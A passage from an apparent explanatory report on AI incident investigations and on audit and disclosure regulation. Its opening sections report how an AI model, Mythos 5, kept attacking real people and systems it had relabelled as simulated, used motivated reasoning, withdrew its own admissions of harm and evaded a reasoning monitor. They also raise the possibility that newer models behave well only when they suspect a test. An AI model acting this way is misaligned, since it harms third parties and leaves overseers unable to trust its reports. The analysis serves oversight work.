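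Those answers were inconsistent. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its normal answers and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that its operators supposedly wouldn't read. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of cases. Anthropic also used its tool for translating activations into English. For 19 per cent of the actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the translations suggested that the system was real, which the company treats as weak support.

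One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the same biased reasoning and treated the targets as simulated.

### Two analyses of one incident

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the British incident. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models much less aggressive.

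*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's experiments. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Mythos 5's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the record the model would rely on contained a false description. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

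When asked after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

This differs from Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the model, perhaps because the two experiments used different incidents or put the text in different positions. Anthropic's sentence was in the latest result the model had seen, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a summary, followed by up to 50 turns of new work. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that such distance matters, though nobody seems to have tested it on the British transcript.

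Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from the answers of several models. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as bait. The argument is invalid because many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers infer that the model's reasoning favoured whatever allowed it to finish the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" but concede that the motive is difficult to analyse.

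The gap between what a model says and what it does depends partly on what the model is asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. An investigator's view of several models would therefore have depended on which question they asked.

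### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI differ most over why newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

AISI's doubt comes from a larger evaluation with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. If they behaved well because they suspected a test, they might behave worse in ordinary use.

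OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had taken them to be real.

Anthropic has some evidence for its view. Its September assessment reports that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI can't examine this properly because it lacks detailed information about how the models were trained. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since only one of the two explanations credits its training. Experiments that suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test could help show which explanation is right, but they require access to the weights.

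The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's re-creations of several incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took out-of-scope or similarly harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs. This is far above AISI's figures for the same two models, though AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Neither set of results predicts how often such models would act this way in real use.

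### Beyond the transcripts

The published accounts of the Anthropic and British incidents agree on what the agents did, when they did it and which models were involved. They don't establish what Mythos 5 believed or why it persisted. More transcripts of the same kind are unlikely to settle this, because the reliability of the reasoning written in them is in doubt.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says such an investigation would require: the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. An even more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks at first, to provide transcripts from beyond the dates of the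 incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. That is much more than OpenAI's six days, but the terms Anthropic describes do not mention searching or changing the training data.

Even full access to training data may not reveal the cause of a model's behavior. Anthropic searched its training data and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

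Anthropic's tests before release had also missed the problem. None of them had given a model a task with no permitted solution in a setting with mixed signs of being real or simulated, so their transcripts could not show how a model would behave in that situation. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

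## What auditors and regulators have obtained

METR can read Anthropic's transcripts because Anthropic agreed to show them. Regulators often deal with companies that would rather not cooperate, so they need the powers to demand a record, check it, and act on what they find. Few of the rules now in place give anyone all three powers. The table covers the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | What companies must hand over or publish | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
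|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Documents and access to the model, on request | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | Documents, explanations of algorithms, data for researchers | The European Commission, approved researchers, and an auditor the platform pays | 6% of worldwide turnover |
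| California's frontier AI law | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | No routine outside check | 1 million dollars per violation |
| New York State's frontier AI law, from January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Nothing that anyone can enforce | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | None |
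| New York City's hiring law | A yearly summary of a bias audit | An auditor the employer hires | 1,500 dollars per violation per day |

### The European powers

The AI Act applies in stages. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and enforcement followed a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The newest ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

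But the rules for high-risk systems, including software that scores loan applicants or sorts CVs, will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Someone refused a loan today therefore can't rely on the Act's logging duties. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published their first standard under the Act only in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has merely bought itself time and that the changes are more cosmetic than real.

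Even after 2027, a company that supplies loan-scoring software will normally assess its own compliance. Outside bodies will assess only some systems, such as certain facial recognition systems. Verma, Padh and Thelisson report in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that the public does not see companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom share the results.

The powers over general-purpose models are much stronger and already in force. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents. If those are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. It can fine a company for breaking the underlying rules, refusing access or giving a misleading answer.

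The Office may not have enough people to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each of them read one message a minute, they would need about four working days to read the 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face attack. At the same rate, they would need more than two years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first filter left for review.

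Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for a deficient advertising library and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The Commission did not have to show what the researchers would have found. If it had to, a company could benefit from withholding the evidence against it.

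### What the United States requires

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about those risks, but it gives the state no new power to inspect a model. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company. The New York law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

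The main federal instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves".

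The companies have since agreed to a timetable, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The White House says that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

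An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have one month before that board meeting, enough only for Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of assurance. The boards might therefore learn very little from the first reports beyond what the companies had told the auditors.

### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on mandatory audits comes from a much narrower law, New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that the tool is being used.

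The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The city's law doesn't require employers to reach 0.8, the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

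These figures suggest widespread noncompliance but don't prove it. The law applies only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can override a human conclusion. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one gives the score slightly less weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and outsiders can't see how it decided. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may have put the report somewhere obscure, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

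Employers also have a reason not to publish low impact ratios, which could help someone sue them for discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent were above 0.8. If employers with low ratios tend not to publish, the published ratios will look good whatever the tools' actual effects.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours on a larger search and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The city has no central collection, so the researchers had to make their own permanent copies.

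Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.84, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If those applicants were 100 men, of whom the tool advanced 55, and 100 women, of whom it advanced 30, the true ratio would be 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a tool passed the four-fifths rule.

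### An audit of the enforcer

The city's consumer protection department enforces the law, but it relies on complaints. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, so they have little basis for a complaint.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The department had received two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

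The city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, a page from a company that sells bias audits. These violations are only potential because the state auditors were also unsure which employers the law covers. Secrecy didn't cause the department's failure, since the state auditors found many more potential violations at the same companies.

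Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. In a follow-up to a separate audit, the comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use (City & State, 2026).

Agencies can unintentionally misdescribe their systems. *New York State needs better oversight* (2025) describes an audit of state agencies in which one agency said it used no AI because it didn't think facial recognition counted. An auditor who asked only whether the agency used AI would have missed that system. Another agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice-recognition software it used to confirm people's identities.

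### Records that changed a decision

Courts can get records disclosed when a transparency law fails to, because they can order a particular party to hand over a particular record. In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using a formula derived from past cases. When those affected asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. They sued, and the court ordered the state to disclose it.

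Experts then found that the state had discarded most of its historical records because of errors and had built the formula on the few that remained. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget system violated the claimants' constitutional right to due process, and the state had to replace it. The formula was simple enough to fit on a spreadsheet, but the experts still needed records of how the state had made it to find the fault. This is the kind of traceability Kroll asks for.

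A court order can also reveal which employers use AI hiring tools, which the researchers in New York could not determine. In 2025, a federal judge ordered Workday, a maker of hiring software, to list the employers that had switched on certain AI features. The order came in a lawsuit that accuses the company of discriminating against older applicants. Workday could identify these employers even if they disclosed nothing on their own websites.

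Regulators can sometimes compel disclosure under laws that don't mention AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

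An FTC subpoena shows only that the agency is investigating. But the agency can compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with what employees wrote to each other, which outsiders could not do with a published safety report. In consumer protection cases, the FTC normally requires the company to swear that it has handed over everything the demand covers, so whoever signs takes a risk if the answer is incomplete.

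### The twenty feet that Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of all this. The next day, it sent the federal road safety agency a written report that described the collision but not the dragging.

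California's motor vehicle department, which licensed the taxis, said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended the company's driverless permits that month. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that employees who knew about the dragging had failed to mention it.

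In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a fine of 500,000 dollars. According to Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, the taxi's software had also wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, which is why the taxi tried to pull over. But the video showed the dragging. Cruise's statements to regulators were deceptive, and the deception failed because two of the regulators talked to each other.

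### Checking without trusting

An auditor can use methods that would expose a dishonest company without first deciding whether the company is honest, starting with random sampling. As with the spot checks for substituted models, if 1 per cent of a bank's loan records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. A sample of that size works about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand.

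The bank must not be able to predict which records she will check, so she should fix the list of records first, for example by taking its hash, and then draw the sample. She must also be able to recognise a false record. If she recognises only half of them, her 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching one, and she needs 598 checks to bring the chance back to 95 per cent.

Sampling from the bank's list can't reveal applications that the bank left off it. Financial auditors therefore check in both directions, picking entries from the books and looking for the invoices, then picking invoices from elsewhere and looking for them in the books. The loan auditor could take 300 queries at random from the credit agency's records and check that each one appears in the bank's log. If the bank had left out 1 per cent of its applicants, she would again have a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

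Such a cross-check needs a record that the suspect doesn't control, which can be found in unexpected places. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a young woman in Florida. Tesla told the lawyers suing it that it could not find the detailed crash data. Years later, an expert working for those lawyers found traces on the car's computer showing that it had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla then located its copy, and its lawyers told the jury that the failure to find it earlier had been an honest mistake. In August 2025 the jury held the company partly responsible and awarded about 243 million dollars against it.

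Penalties for false statements discourage even lies that an auditor would probably miss. On a simple calculation, a company gains by lying if the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A company with a worldwide turnover of 50 billion dollars that misled the AI Office could be fined up to 1.5 billion. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, its expected loss would be up to 150 million. For a single violation of California's law, the expected loss at the same odds would be 100,000 dollars. Both figures overstate the likely loss, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. They also leave out the personal risk to executives, who may care more about it than about a fine the shareholders pay.

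### Staff who speak

Internal documents revealed what Meta's employees were doing to its Ad Library, which no sample would have shown. Employees know which questions an auditor has failed to ask, so investigators need to be able to interview them without their managers present, and employees need to be confident that they won't lose their jobs for talking.

A dispute at OpenAI has made that confidence harder to gain. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

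The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably restrict how its employees share secrets, even with an evaluator it invited, and it may also enforce those restrictions most strictly against employees who cause it trouble. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the messages to METR, the policy as it stood at the time, and records of how the company treated other people who broke it, and OpenAI holds most of this evidence.

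The law gives such employees limited protection. California's frontier law protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Whatever the truth about the three dismissals, an auditor who arrives under the White House accord in January should expect some employees to be careful about what they tell her.

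### Can an audit make things worse?

Some critics think weak audits are worse than none, because a company can cite one as assurance about things nobody examined. Gerchick and colleagues cite the term "audit washing" for this practice. When New York's hiring law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would now have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, often use data that doesn't reflect how the employer uses the tool, and examine one tool in a process that may involve several tools and many people. A rejected applicant who reads that the employer's software has passed an independent audit may conclude that she has no case.

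The critics argue that this happens partly because auditors depend on the companies that hire them. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model version that gives the best numbers. Verma, Padh and Thelisson quote the sociologist Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, a company preparing for an audit learns to produce paperwork that auditors can check, and the paperwork may improve while the system stays the same.

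Auditors reply that the fault lies mainly with what the law asks of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules don't specify what access auditors should have, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an auditing company that sells software for complying with the law, yet their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of different groups and the reliability of the data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes borrowing the practice of financial auditors, who test specific claims against criteria fixed in advance and don't certify that a company is good.

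That reply is right about what an audit can guarantee, but it assumes that people read the scope as well as the result, and the evidence from New York suggests that many don't. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that the meaning of "audit" is often vague even in laws that require one, which leaves companies free to exploit the term's reputation. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the published summary to list the omissions next to the result. An employer would find it harder to advertise a ratio of 0.84 if the next line had to disclose that a fifth of the applicants were missing from the calculation and that nobody had tested the tool for age or disability bias.
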